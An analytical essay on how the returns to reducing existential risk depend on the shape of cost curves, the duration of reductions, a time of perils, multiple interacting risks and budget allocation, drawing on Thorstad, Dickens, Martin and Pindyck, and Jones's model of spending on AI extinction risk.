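Even with a thousand years of protection, each halving of the risk is worth less than the last. Once humanity is likely to survive until the protection ends, lowering the risk further adds little. With ten thousand years of protection, the value of a halving peaks when the risk is around 1–2% per century. The next halving, from 1% to 0.5%, adds only 17 centuries.

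In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán models how the value of reducing extinction risk depends on how long the reduction lasts. The modelled action removes one ten-thousandth of the risk. With constant risk and constant value, the action is worth about four hours of present-day civilisation if the reduction lasts five years, 11 days if it lasts 500 years, and 16 days if it lasts 2,000. Quadrupling the duration from 500 to 2,000 years therefore adds less than half to the action's value.

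Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions have effects lasting more than fifty years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have taken a similar step later anyway. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, the "forever" column applies to very few real projects.

### How fast must the cost rise?

If a reduction in risk lasts, its rising value may offset its rising cost. The calculation that follows is new, but it uses only Thorstad's formula for value and the cost curves described earlier. It assumes that a single payment lowers the risk in every later century.

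Each halving of the risk is worth twice as much as the one before. So the return per dollar rises if the cost less than doubles with each halving, and falls if it more than doubles.

To put this in general terms, suppose that each halving costs 2^*a* times as much as the last. This *a* is the same number as Ebel and Mitra's index γ. Once the risk has fallen well below its starting level, the total spending *x* needed to reach a risk *r* is roughly proportional to *r*^(−*a*). The risk is then proportional to *x*^(−1/*a*), and the value of the future, which is close to *v*/*r*, is proportional to

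*x*^(1/*a*)

Returns in value diminish only if *a* is greater than 1. Value grows with the square root of spending if *a* = 2, in proportion to spending if *a* = 1, and with the square of spending if *a* = ½.

If every halving costs the same amount *h*, then *a* = 0 and value doubles with each additional *h* spent. At $10 billion per halving, $40 billion lowers a 16% risk to 1%. By Dickens's count, this raises the expected duration from about 6 centuries to 100. The first halving adds 0.6 centuries per billion dollars and the fourth adds 5, even though each percentage point of risk reduction costs eight times as much in the fourth. If each halving costs twice as much as the last, all four add 0.6 centuries per billion. If each costs four times as much as the last, the fourth adds less than 0.1.

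Polio costs rose at close to the dividing rate. After 2001, total spending grew about fivefold while annual cases fell about fivefold. That gives an *a* of about 1, or somewhat more if the campaign had spent less than $4 billion by 2001. Asteroid costs seem to have risen more slowly. If finding the remaining asteroids 1–10 km wide would cost $1.2 billion and remove 90% of the remaining risk, each halving costs about 1.3 times as much as the last, and *a* is about 0.4. These are rough estimates, and neither danger alone determines how long civilisation will last, but they show that costs can plausibly rise faster or slower than the dividing rate.

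A risk floor changes the result, because the value of the future cannot exceed *v*/*F*, where *F* is the floor. Suppose the floor is 1% and each $10 billion halves the risk above it. Starting from 16%, each successive $10 billion adds 5.5, 9.3, 13.7, 16.8, 16.5 and then 12.9 centuries. The total value follows an S-shaped curve, and returns begin to diminish when the risk falls to twice the floor. In Jones's baseline, spending can remove at most half of the starting risk. With those proportions, returns would diminish from the first dollar even if every reduction were permanent.

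Impatience has the same effect as a floor. If people discount the future at a rate *d* per century for reasons other than extinction, its value is roughly *v*/(*r* + *d*), which cannot exceed *v*/*d*. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, note that macroeconomic models typically use a discount rate of about 5% a year. At that rate, the whole future is worth at most about twenty years of the present. Permanently halving a risk of 16% per century adds about four months, and halving it again adds two. So the increasing returns in Dickens's argument also require people to value distant centuries almost as much as their own.

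Reducing risk is worth more if the value of each century grows. If that value grows in proportion to time, the expected value of the future is close to *v*/*r*² when the risk is small. Each halving of the risk is then worth four times as much as the last, and returns diminish only if *a* is greater than 2. If value grows with the square of time, returns diminish only if *a* is greater than 3.

The next table compares the shapes, assuming constant value per century and no impatience. "Increasing" means each further dollar adds more value than the one before.

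| Cost curve | Cost of each halving | Returns if the reduction lasts one century | Returns if it lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Halves each time | Constant | Increasing, without limit as the risk nears zero |
| S-shaped, with a normal tail | Falls | Increasing, then diminishing | Increasing |
| Constant cost per halving | Constant | Diminishing | Increasing |
| Power law, *a* below 1 | Rises, but less than doubles | Diminishing | Increasing |
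| Power law, *a* = 1 | Doubles | Diminishing | Constant |
| Power law, *a* above 1 | More than doubles | Diminishing | Diminishing |
| Constant cost of halving the part above a floor *F* | Rises; no halving is possible from 2*F* or below | Diminishing | Increasing until the risk is 2*F*, then diminishing |

### If the danger is only temporary

Carl Shulman, another commenter on Dickens's post, objected to assuming a constant risk. If the risk is 50% in every century, the chance of surviving a million years, a typical lifespan for a mammal species, is about 1 in 10^3000. At 25%, it is about 1 in 10^1250. Shulman called such odds absurd because they treat it as certain that the risk will stay constant. Nobody knows enough about the next ten thousand centuries to rule out survival so firmly.

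Sittler had already asked when a constant risk would be plausible. If most of the danger comes from a few causes, such as pandemics and wars between major powers, surviving for a thousand centuries would be strong evidence that people had learned to control them. The risk would then fall over time. But if people keep inventing dangerous technologies, every century could bring a new risk, however well they had learned to handle the old ones. If reaching safety required surviving 500 inventions that each carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of success would be less than 1%.

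The alternative that Shulman prefers is a time of perils, in which the risk is high for a limited period and very low afterwards. Suppose that the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, with a risk *r* in each, and that *S* is the value of the safe future that follows. Thorstad finds that removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth

*fv* · [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) · *S*

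The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is always less than *v*. The second term is the risk removed this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. If *S* is large, almost all the value comes from the second term.

In one of Sittler's examples, the risk is 10% per century for a thousand years and 0.1% afterwards. Halving this century's risk adds about 20 centuries, compared with half a century if the risk stayed constant. Thorstad shows how much the gain depends on the length of the dangerous period. With a risk of 20% per century that later drops to 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, about 3 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

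A time of perils makes risk reduction much more valuable, but it does not make each further reduction more valuable than the last. In Thorstad's formula, the value is proportional to *f*, the reduction in this century's risk, so every percentage point removed is worth the same. Returns therefore diminish if each point costs more to remove than the last.

If a reduction lasts for the whole dangerous period, humanity reaches safety with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*, where *r* is the reduced risk per century and *N* is the number of dangerous centuries. If the danger lasts two centuries, halving a 20% risk per century three times raises that probability by 17, 9 and then 5 percentage points. If it lasts ten centuries, four halvings raise it by 24, 25, 18 and 11 points. The second halving is worth slightly more than the first because making one century safer is more useful when humanity is more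 likely to survive the others. Once the total risk is low, each halving again adds about half as much as the last.

If *A* is the value of a long and safe future, and *R* is the total risk of never reaching it, the expected value is roughly

*V* = (1 − *R*) · *A*

A commenter called MichaelA pointed out to Dickens that removing one percentage point of total risk is worth a hundredth of *A*, however many points are left. Halving a total risk of 10% raises the value of the future by about 5% of its potential, but halving a total risk of 1% raises it by only 0.5%. Dickens's claim holds for a constant risk per century, but the opposite holds for total risk.

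Sittler, following Ord, calls this equation the trivial model. He warns that *R* and *A* are very hard to estimate, and that the model assigns no value to the centuries humanity lives through before a catastrophe. But these weaknesses mostly affect how much a point of total risk is worth. Each point is still worth nearly the same as any other, as long as the safe future is far more valuable than the dangerous period.

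Shulman used Ord's estimates of a one-in-six risk this century and, as Shulman read them, another one in six over the rest of history. Dickens accepted that, on those figures, reducing this century's risk is almost certainly more cost-effective than long-term work. But he replied that long-term work could still be better, and gave the hypothetical example of a 10% risk this century and a 90% risk over all later centuries.

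If *r₁* is this century's risk and *R₂* is the risk over the rest of history, the value is (1 − *r₁*)(1 − *R₂*) · *A*. On Ord's figures, removing a point from either risk is worth the same. On Dickens's figures, removing a point from the later risk is worth nine times as much, because humanity would probably survive this century but probably wouldn't survive the rest. Dickens did not think such figures were very likely. They also affect only when to reduce the risk. Within each period, every point is still worth the same, so returns follow the cost curve.

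### Is there a time of perils?

Thorstad doubts that the risk will soon fall as far as this argument requires. He considers the idea that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. If even a country with only 5% of the world's population joined a single world government, the number of people its government looks after would grow just twentyfold. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. He thinks this would raise concern about existential risk by much too little.

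Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural existential risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total existential risk of 1 in 6. Thorstad expects settlements within the solar system to offer little protection against engineered diseases or hostile AI. More distant settlements might help, but not for many thousands of years. He also examines an argument, which depends on economic growth models, that richer societies will buy more safety. In a footnote to the later version of his paper, *High risk, low reward*, he leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing other risks.

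In *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (2020), Dickens gives another reason to expect continuing danger. Ord's estimates for the next century are about 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for AI. The newer dangers look larger, so technologies nobody has thought of yet could be even more dangerous. A less worrying explanation, which Dickens mentions but does not find compelling, is that people may overestimate dangers they do not yet understand and lower their estimates as they learn more.

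None of this shows that the risk will stay high forever. If it falls slowly, or only after many dangerous centuries, a safe future is still possible but less likely. Under the default assumptions in Muñoz Morán's report, adding a second dangerous period after the first lowers the value of a five-year reduction in risk by only about a fifth.

### When nobody knows the later risk

Shulman's objection does not require confidence that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 90% chance that every later century will carry a 10% risk, and a 10% chance that each will carry only a 0.01% risk. By Dickens's count, civilisation's expected duration would be ten centuries in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The weighted average is 1,009 centuries, and the less likely case accounts for 99% of it. Averaging the risks instead would give 9% per century and an expected duration of only 11 centuries.

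With this uncertainty, each percentage point removed from this century's risk adds about ten centuries to the expected length of the future, whether that risk is 10% or 1%. The return on spending therefore still falls if each further point costs more to remove.

Uncertainty also reduces the advantage of lasting measures, unless they would work in a world that is already very safe. If this century's risk is 10%, halving it for one century adds about 50 centuries. A lasting measure that would also halve a later risk of 10%, but not one of 0.01%, would raise the gain only to 59 centuries. If it could halve even the 0.01% risk, the gain would be about 1,009 centuries. The commenter Alex HT doubted that anyone could easily halve a risk already so low.

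Fifty centuries without a catastrophe would lower the chance that the risk was 10% all along from 90% to about 4%, and the expected risk in the next century from 9% to 0.5%. From today's point of view, then, an unknown constant risk is much like a time of perils. Shulman compares this to a result by the economist Martin Weitzman, who found that when people do not know the right discount rate, their valuation of the distant future depends mostly on the lowest plausible rate.

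The same reasoning applies to a floor on the risk. If the floor is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% per century, the limit on the expected duration averages 5,050 centuries, but a floor midway between the two would limit it to about 200. Lasting reductions can therefore have increasing returns for longer than a planner would expect from the average floor.

### Does a higher risk make people willing to pay more?

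In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng found that a higher probability of extinction can either raise or lower people's willingness to reduce it. He compared this with a house threatened by fire. As the house becomes more likely to burn down, it makes less sense to spend money on decorating it, but clearing the surrounding land seems to make more sense.

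*Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (Ng, 2018) explains why a larger extinction risk could make prevention either more or less valuable. There is more risk to remove, but people are also less sure of surviving to enjoy the benefits. If the extra risk comes from something beyond anyone's control, such as a collision in space, only the second effect applies.

A simple case shows how the balance can change. Suppose that people cannot change a background risk *u*, but can remove a fraction *f* of another risk *p* in every century. The gain is

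*v*/[*u* + (1 − *f*)*p*] − *v*/(*u* + *p*)

The gain rises with *p* until *p* reaches *u*/√(1 − *f*), then falls. If the background risk is 1% per century, halving the other risk forever adds about 4 centuries when that risk is 0.1%, 17 when it is 1.4%, and about 4 when it is 20%. With no background risk, the gain always falls as *p* rises, as in Thorstad's formula for a lasting reduction.

In his essay on unknown risks, Dickens questions two assumptions in Ng's 2016 model: that a fixed investment removes a fixed proportion of the risk, and that a single investment lowers the risk permanently. Dickens suspects that the same investment could remove a larger proportion when the risk is high, which would favour acting early, and he is unsure whether a single investment can have permanent effects.

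Growiec and Prettner are more pessimistic. They argue that if people come to believe extinction is more likely, they become less patient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner assume that people discount the future only because they or humanity might not survive. For someone who cares only about their own life, the discount rate is roughly their individual chance of dying plus the chance of human extinction. Someone who cares about their descendants discounts less for their own death, because their children can enjoy what they leave behind. But the extinction part of the discount rate remains, because nobody's children would survive extinction.

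This describes one of Ng's two effects, the one that is decisive for investments that only make the future richer, like decorating the house. Ng argues that treating the discount rate as fixed is a mistake for an investment that reduces the risk of extinction, because the investment lowers the rate. A society that cuts its extinction risk from 1% a year to 0.5% has more reason to value the future, including the benefits of cutting the risk again.

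## What changes when there are several risks at once?

Humanity faces several existential risks at once and has to survive all of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

*S* = (1 − *r₁*)(1 − *r₂*) … (1 − *rₙ*)

Reducing one risk makes reducing the others more valuable. Suppose there are two risks, and one is 10%. If the other is 50%, removing the 10% risk raises the chance of survival from 45% to 50%, a gain of 5 percentage points. If the other is 1%, removing the 10% risk raises the chance of survival from 89.1% to 99%, a gain of 9.9 points.

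If *S* is the current chance of surviving all the risks, eliminating a risk *r* raises that chance by *S* · *r*/(1 − *r*), so the benefit is more than proportional to the size of the risk. For example, if one risk is 90% and the other is 10%, eliminating the larger adds 81 percentage points and eliminating the smaller adds one.

Partial reductions follow the same pattern. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it brings the overall chance of survival to 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

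### When the interaction is large enough to matter

These examples involve very high risks. When Elga posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter, Vasco, objected that the interaction hardly matters if every risk is below about 10%, because the overall gain is then close to the sum of the separate reductions. Elga agreed that the difference is modest in that range. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, cutting the first risk by a small amount helps only 10% more than cutting the second by the same amount. Elga added that Ord says much the same about risks close to zero in an appendix to *The Precipice*.

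If Ord's one-in-six estimate of the total risk this century is right, eliminating all but one of the risks would make removing a percentage point from the remaining risk at most 20% more valuable. If the cost per point doubles each time the risk halves, that gain would offset only a small part of the rise in cost.

The product rule can produce increasing returns, but only at much higher levels of risk. Suppose a planner divides money equally among ten equal risks, and halving each risk always costs the same amount. Each further dollar adds more to the chance of survival than the last until each risk is down to 10%, when the total risk is still 65%. With two equal risks, returns stop increasing when the total risk falls to 75%.

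The interaction is stronger if the risks share a cause. Suppose two 10% risks both depend on whether international cooperation breaks down, so that either both catastrophes happen or neither does. Removing one risk then adds nothing to the chance of survival, and removing the second adds 10 percentage points. If the risks were independent, removing the first would add 9 points and removing the second would add 10.

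### Background risk over many centuries

Other risks matter much more when they continue into later centuries, because they limit how long humanity can expect to benefit from reducing any one risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) calls these other risks background risk and argues that a leading estimate of the value of biosecurity leaves them out.

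The estimate comes from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They consider a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe, and assume that humanity would otherwise continue for a million years with a population of ten billion. Thorstad adds the other risks. If *b* is the biological risk per century and *r* is the risk from all causes, the programme adds

0.01*b* / [*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)]

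centuries to humanity's expected future if it works in every century, and 0.01*b*/*r* if it works only in this one. The table shows the cost of each year of human life gained, using one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of the biological risk, 0.005–0.014% per century.

| Risk per century from all causes | Cost per life-year if the reduction lasts | Cost per life-year if it lasts one century |
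|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |
| 1% | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 |

Lowering the total risk from 20% to 1% makes a lasting programme 400 times as cost-effective and a temporary one 20 times as cost-effective. If we counted only survival through this century, the same change would make either programme 24% more valuable.

Thorstad notes that a lower background risk might also make further reductions harder. This is likely if the risk is low because people have already taken the measures that work against many dangers at once, such as improving disease surveillance or strengthening international institutions.

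For anyone who works on a single risk, all the other risks set something like a floor under total risk. Even if reductions last and each halving costs the same, the returns on that work diminish once the risk is smaller than all the others combined. A planner who can reduce every risk does not face this limit. With three risks of 1% per century each, and at most one catastrophe in any century, permanently removing one risk extends humanity's expected future from 33 centuries to 50, and removing a second extends it to 100.

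### How to divide a budget

Suppose a planner wants to keep the total risk this century as low as possible. If returns diminish and the risks are small, the planner should divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each risk removes the same amount of risk. Otherwise, moving money from one risk to another would lower the total. For example, if the last billion dollars removes 0.2 percentage points from one risk and 0.1 from another, moving a billion from the second to the first lowers the total by roughly 0.1 points.

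The rule gives a simple answer when each risk has a constant cost per halving. Let *k₁* and *k₂* be those costs. The last dollar removes *r₁* ln 2/*k₁* from the first risk and *r₂* ln 2/*k₂* from the second, and these are equal when

*r₁*/*r₂* = *k₁*/*k₂*

If one risk costs twice as much to halve as another, the planner should leave it twice as large. The starting levels determine which risk gets money first, but they don't affect the ratio once the planner is spending on both. For larger risks, the same ratio applies to the odds, *r*/(1 − *r*).

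Suppose risk A starts at 16% and each halving costs $10 billion, while risk B starts at 1% and each halving costs $5 billion. The first billion dollars removes about eight times as much risk if it goes to A rather than B, although B is cheaper to halve. The planner should spend about $30 billion on A alone, which brings it down to 2%, and then spend two dollars on A for every dollar on B. The next table shows the combined risk under this plan, ignoring the small chance that both catastrophes would happen.

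| Combined risk | Cost of this halving | Average cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| From 17% to 8.5% | $10.9 billion | $1.3 billion |
| From 8.5% to 4.25% | $12.1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| From 4.25% to 2.1% | $14.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| From 2.1% to 1.1% | $15 billion | $14.1 billion |

The cost per point rises throughout, because the planner always buys the cheapest reduction available and neither risk gets cheaper to reduce as it falls. The cost per halving also rises at first, even though it is constant for each risk separately. Early on, B is too small to be worth spending on, so the whole reduction has to come from A. Later, halving the total means halving both risks, which costs *k₁* + *k₂*.

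When there are more risks to choose from, the cost of reducing risk still rises, but more slowly. With ten identical risks, a planner can spend ten times as much as with one before the cost per point doubles.

Elga and colleagues work out the best way to divide a budget among several risks when returns are constant, meaning that each dollar spent on a given risk removes the same number of percentage points. For each risk, the planner divides the chance of surviving it by the number of percentage points that the whole budget would add to that chance. The risk with the lowest ratio gets money first. Spending on it raises its ratio, and once that reaches the next-lowest ratio, the planner starts funding that risk too, and so on. All the risks that receive money end up with the same ratio.

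Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of surviving one risk and a 60% chance of surviving another. The whole budget would add 20 percentage points to the first chance or 30 to the second, so the ratios of current chance to possible gain are 1.5 and 2. The best plan is to spend three-quarters of the budget on the first risk, even though each dollar adds fewer points there. This raises the chance of surviving both from 18% to 30.4%, while spending everything on the second risk would raise it only to 27%.

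When the risks are low, constant returns usually lead to the opposite advice, which is to spend the whole budget on one risk. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of surviving one risk and a 97% chance of surviving another, and the budget would add 2 points to the first or 1 to the second. Dividing each chance by the points the budget would add gives ratios of 47.5 and 97. No split of the budget can make the ratios equal, so all of it should go to the first risk, which has the lower ratio. A donor with a small budget is in a similar position even if returns diminish, because a small sum hardly changes the cost of reducing any risk.

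### When it is better to concentrate

With increasing returns, dividing money so that the last dollar spent on each risk has the same effect can be the worst choice. Suppose two risks each start at 8%, and spending *x* billion dollars on either lowers it to 8% · (1 − *x*²/400), so that $20 billion eliminates it. If a planner divides $20 billion equally, each risk falls to 6%, for a total reduction of 4 percentage points. The last dollar spent on each risk has the same effect, as the rule requires, but spending the full $20 billion on one risk would remove 8 points.

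On an S-shaped curve, the best way to divide a budget between risks depends on the size of the budget. Suppose there are two risks like the earlier 1% risk that fell fastest after $20 billion of spending. A planner should spend the whole budget on one of them if it is less than $40 billion, and divide it equally if it is more.

The set-up costs and interlocking parts that cause increasing returns therefore give a small funder a reason to choose one risk. They also give several small funders a reason to coordinate, since otherwise each could start a different project that none can afford to finish.

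### Catastrophes that make people poorer

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies a related problem in which catastrophes leave humanity alive but poorer. The disasters are independent, each kind can happen repeatedly, and each occurrence permanently reduces consumption. The benefit of preventing one kind is society's willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that people would give up forever to be rid of it. The cost is the share they would actually have to give up.

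In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. People would give up 33% of their consumption to prevent one if it were the only threat. When both threaten, they would give up 40% to prevent just one, because the other would leave them poorer and make a further loss more painful. They would give up 60% to prevent both, less than twice the 40% for one, because paying to prevent the first would leave them poorer and make the second payment more painful.

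If people would give up 40% of consumption to prevent either of two catastrophes alone, and preventing each costs 35%, each looks worthwhile on its own. But after agreeing to pay 40% to prevent the first, people would give up only a third of what remains to prevent the second, which is less than its cost, so society does best by preventing exactly one.

The full model gives a general rule. Let *wᵢ* be the willingness to pay to prevent catastrophe *i*, let *τᵢ* be its cost, and let *η* measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Martin and Pindyck convert both into changes in well-being:

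*Bᵢ* = (1 − *wᵢ*)^(1−*η*) − 1 and *Kᵢ* = (1 − *τᵢ*)^(1−*η*) − 1

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + sum of the *Bᵢ*) / (product of the (1 + *Kᵢ*))

The benefits of preventing several catastrophes add up, but the costs multiply, so a catastrophe that would be worth preventing on its own may not be worth preventing if society is already paying to prevent others.

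In one of their examples, *η* is 2 and there are three catastrophes. Preventing the first costs a third of consumption, and people would pay half. Preventing the second or the third costs a fifth, and people would pay three-eighths.

| Catastrophes prevented | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First only | 1.33 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

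The best choice is to prevent the second and third catastrophes but not the first. A planner who considered them one at a time would instead prevent the first, then the second, and stop. So taking the best measure first, as on the abatement curve, can lead to the wrong set of measures when each one uses up a large share of the economy.

The same thing happens with many small threats. Suppose there are many identical catastrophes, people would pay 2% of consumption to prevent each one, and preventing each one costs 1.5%. Society should prevent 17 of them if *η* is 2, and only six if *η* is 4. Preventing each one costs the same share of consumption, but people have less left to spend each time, so the sacrifice grows.

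Martin and Pindyck also apply the model to seven real threats, using figures they call very rough. With *η* at 2, society should act against a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not against earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With *η* at 4, it should act against the climate catastrophe but no longer against bioterrorism or storms. A higher *η* means greater aversion to large losses, which favours preventing the climate catastrophe because it is unlikely but severe in their figures.

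These results assume that people survive the catastrophes. In this model, a second survivable threat makes preventing the first more valuable because it would leave people poorer and in greater need of what they still had. If the second threat is extinction, prevention becomes less valuable because there might be nobody left to benefit. Catastrophes that kill some people but not everyone do not reverse the first result. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, include pandemics that kill part of the population and find that the threat of economic disasters still raises the amount people would pay to prevent the pandemics.

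The cost-side effect does apply to extinction risks, because any expensive programme leaves people with less to spend on the next. It is negligible when the programmes are few and cheap relative to the economy. It also disappears when *η* is 1, and society should then prevent every catastrophe for which the benefit of prevention exceeds the cost.

### What if governments have already divided the money well?

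Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use the rule for dividing a budget to avoid estimating any cost curve. They suppose that the world's policymakers care only about people alive today and divide spending among dangers so that the last dollar spent on each does equal good. They then ask where a small donor who cares equally about all generations should give.

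Suppose one catastrophe would kill everyone and another would kill a tenth of the population. If policymakers spend so that the last dollar on each saves the same expected number of lives, the last dollar spent on the smaller catastrophe must cut its probability by ten times as much as the last dollar spent on extinction cuts the probability of extinction. The donor's choice then depends on the long-run effects. If the population would fully recover from the smaller catastrophe, preventing extinction is far better value. If the population would stay a tenth smaller forever, the two are equally good.

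In general, the value of the donor's last dollar is proportional to

(share of all present and future lives lost) / (share of present lives lost)

This ratio is 1 for every near-term extinction risk, and it can also be 1 for lesser catastrophes. Alexandrie and Eden argue that in standard economic models of fertility, a disaster that destroys the same share of people and productive resources leaves the population permanently smaller by that share. They conclude that preventing extinction may not be uniquely cost-effective.

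If the argument is right, a further dollar would do equal good against asteroids, engineered pandemics and hostile AI, however steep their cost curves. AI Impacts' estimates cast doubt on the argument's premise but do not refute it. They imply that removing the same amount of extinction risk costs over a hundred times as much by cutting emissions as by geoengineering. But they are rough averages for whole programmes, not the cost of the next reduction, and cutting emissions also prevents a great deal of harm short of extinction.

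The way governments make decisions gives stronger reasons for doubt. In the argument, a single planner makes policy for the whole world, but each country mostly protects its own citizens. If a country with 4% of the world's population counted only its own citizens' lives, it would stop spending on a global risk when its last dollar there still saved 25 times as many lives worldwide as its last dollar on a domestic danger. Global risks would then receive too little money even if every government planned perfectly.

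The argument also assumes that governments spend something on every risk and that returns diminish. If they spend nothing on a risk because they have never considered it, the first dollar spent on it could be worth far more than the ratio suggests. If returns increase instead, equal returns on the last dollar spent on each risk may be a sign that governments have divided the money badly. In practice, risks also don't have separate budgets, because the same disease surveillance can help against both mild epidemics and ones that threaten everyone.

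Alexandrie and Eden also acknowledge that governments may cut their own spending when they expect donors to step in. They suggest this is less of a problem if the donor pays for advocacy to change how governments spend.

Experiments by Elga and colleagues suggest that people do not naturally equalise returns across risks. In the first experiment, 783 Americans each divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters, in six different cases. Participants spread the money more evenly than the best plans did, averaging 1.03 compared with 0.83 on a scale where an equal three-way split scores 1.10. They gave more to disasters where money would achieve more, but did not respond enough to how likely each disaster was. The participants were not policymakers, and many of the imaginary risks were far higher than any real estimate, so the error may not be the same size for governments.

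If money is divided too evenly between risks, the next dollar can do much more good against one than another. Suppose two extinction risks both start at 1%, and each halving costs $10 billion for the first and $1 billion for the second. If governments spend $10 billion on each, the first falls to 0.5% and the second to about 0.001%. Alexandrie and Eden's ratio is 1 for both, but the next dollar removes about 51 times as much risk from the first as from the second.

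## How do economic models draw the curve, and how much depends on it?

Economists who ask how much a society should spend on safety need a risk function. Nobody has measured one for existential risk, so the economists in this section all assumed its shape. Only some of their conclusions would hold with a different curve.

### Jones's curve for AI risk

Jones asks how much people should spend to lower the risk of extinction from AI, at first counting only the lives of people alive today. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP in response.

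In the model, people spend money over one period, normally ten years, and the risk arrives once, at the end. If each person spends *x*, the probability of extinction is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ₀* + *φδ₀* · *e*^(−*αNx*)

Here *δ₀* is the risk with no spending, and *φ* is the share of that risk that money can remove. The first term is therefore the floor. The second term is the removable risk, which starts at *φδ₀* and shrinks by the same proportion with each further dollar, so every halving of it costs the same. *N* is the number of people, *Nx* is total spending, and *α* measures how effective the spending is.

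The baseline values described earlier are *δ₀* = 1%, *φ* = 0.5, and an *α* at which spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Jones adopts the function "to make additional progress" and offers no evidence for its shape.

### How much to spend on that curve

If everyone spends another dollar, the risk falls by *αNφδ₀* · *e*^(−*αNx*). People should keep spending until that reduction is worth exactly a dollar to each of them:

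*αNφδ₀* · *e*^(−*αNx*) · *L* = 1

*L* is the value, in today's money, of the life people would have left after the danger passed. In the baseline, it is about 120 times a year's consumption. It falls as spending rises, because people with less left to consume value each dollar more.

With the baseline numbers, and with *s* as the share of GDP spent in each of the ten years, the condition becomes roughly

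2^(10*s*) = 4.23 · (1 − *s*)²

The solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a risk of 0.67%. The next table gives some of Jones's other results, each found by changing one number from the baseline.

| Case | Best share of GDP, each year for ten years | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk, half of it removable | 15.8% | 0.67% |
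| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending on safety does not always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk, safety is poor value for money. If it removes 80%, most of the removable risk is gone before spending reaches the baseline budget, which leaves less to gain from spending more.

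If the starting risk is 0.1%, people should spend nothing. This is because, with an exponential curve, the point at which they should stop spending depends on how much removable risk is left and hardly at all on how much there was at the start. With starting risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, they stop when 0.14, 0.17 and 0.20 percentage points of removable risk are left, respectively. The level rises slightly only because people who have spent more are poorer. With a starting risk of 0.1%, the removable part is 0.05 points, which is already below the stopping level. On the baseline numbers, spending anything is worthwhile only if the starting risk is above about 0.24%.

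Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen numbers. The starting risk varied from 0% to 2%, and the removable share of it from 0% to 100%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% in 65%. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%. Every run used the same exponential curve, so the results don't show how much the answer depends on the curve's shape. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

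The model also has a problem with how it counts costs. Its condition for the best spending appears to compare the whole benefit with only one year's cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP, but it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about 0.4 years' consumption if the life ahead is worth 120 years' consumption. Jones's introduction avoids this problem by spreading the amount people would pay over ten to twenty years.

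Counting all ten years of spending has the same effect as dividing the starting risk by ten. The best share of GDP to spend would then be zero if the starting risk is 1%, 8.3% if it is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. So heavy spending could still be justified at those estimates, but not at the 1% that Jones calls relatively conservative.

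### What a different curve would change

We can test how much depends on the curve's shape by keeping Jones's condition and baseline numbers and changing only the curve. In the next table, spending the first year's GDP, not counting any set-up cost, always removes half of the removable risk. If all ten years of spending count, the same shares apply to a starting risk of 10%, and every remaining risk is ten times as high.

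| Curve | Best share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's curve | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The same, without a floor | 23.2% | 0.20% |
| Power law above the floor (*b* = 1) | 11.8% | 0.73% |
| Straight line down to the floor | 20.0% | 0.50% |
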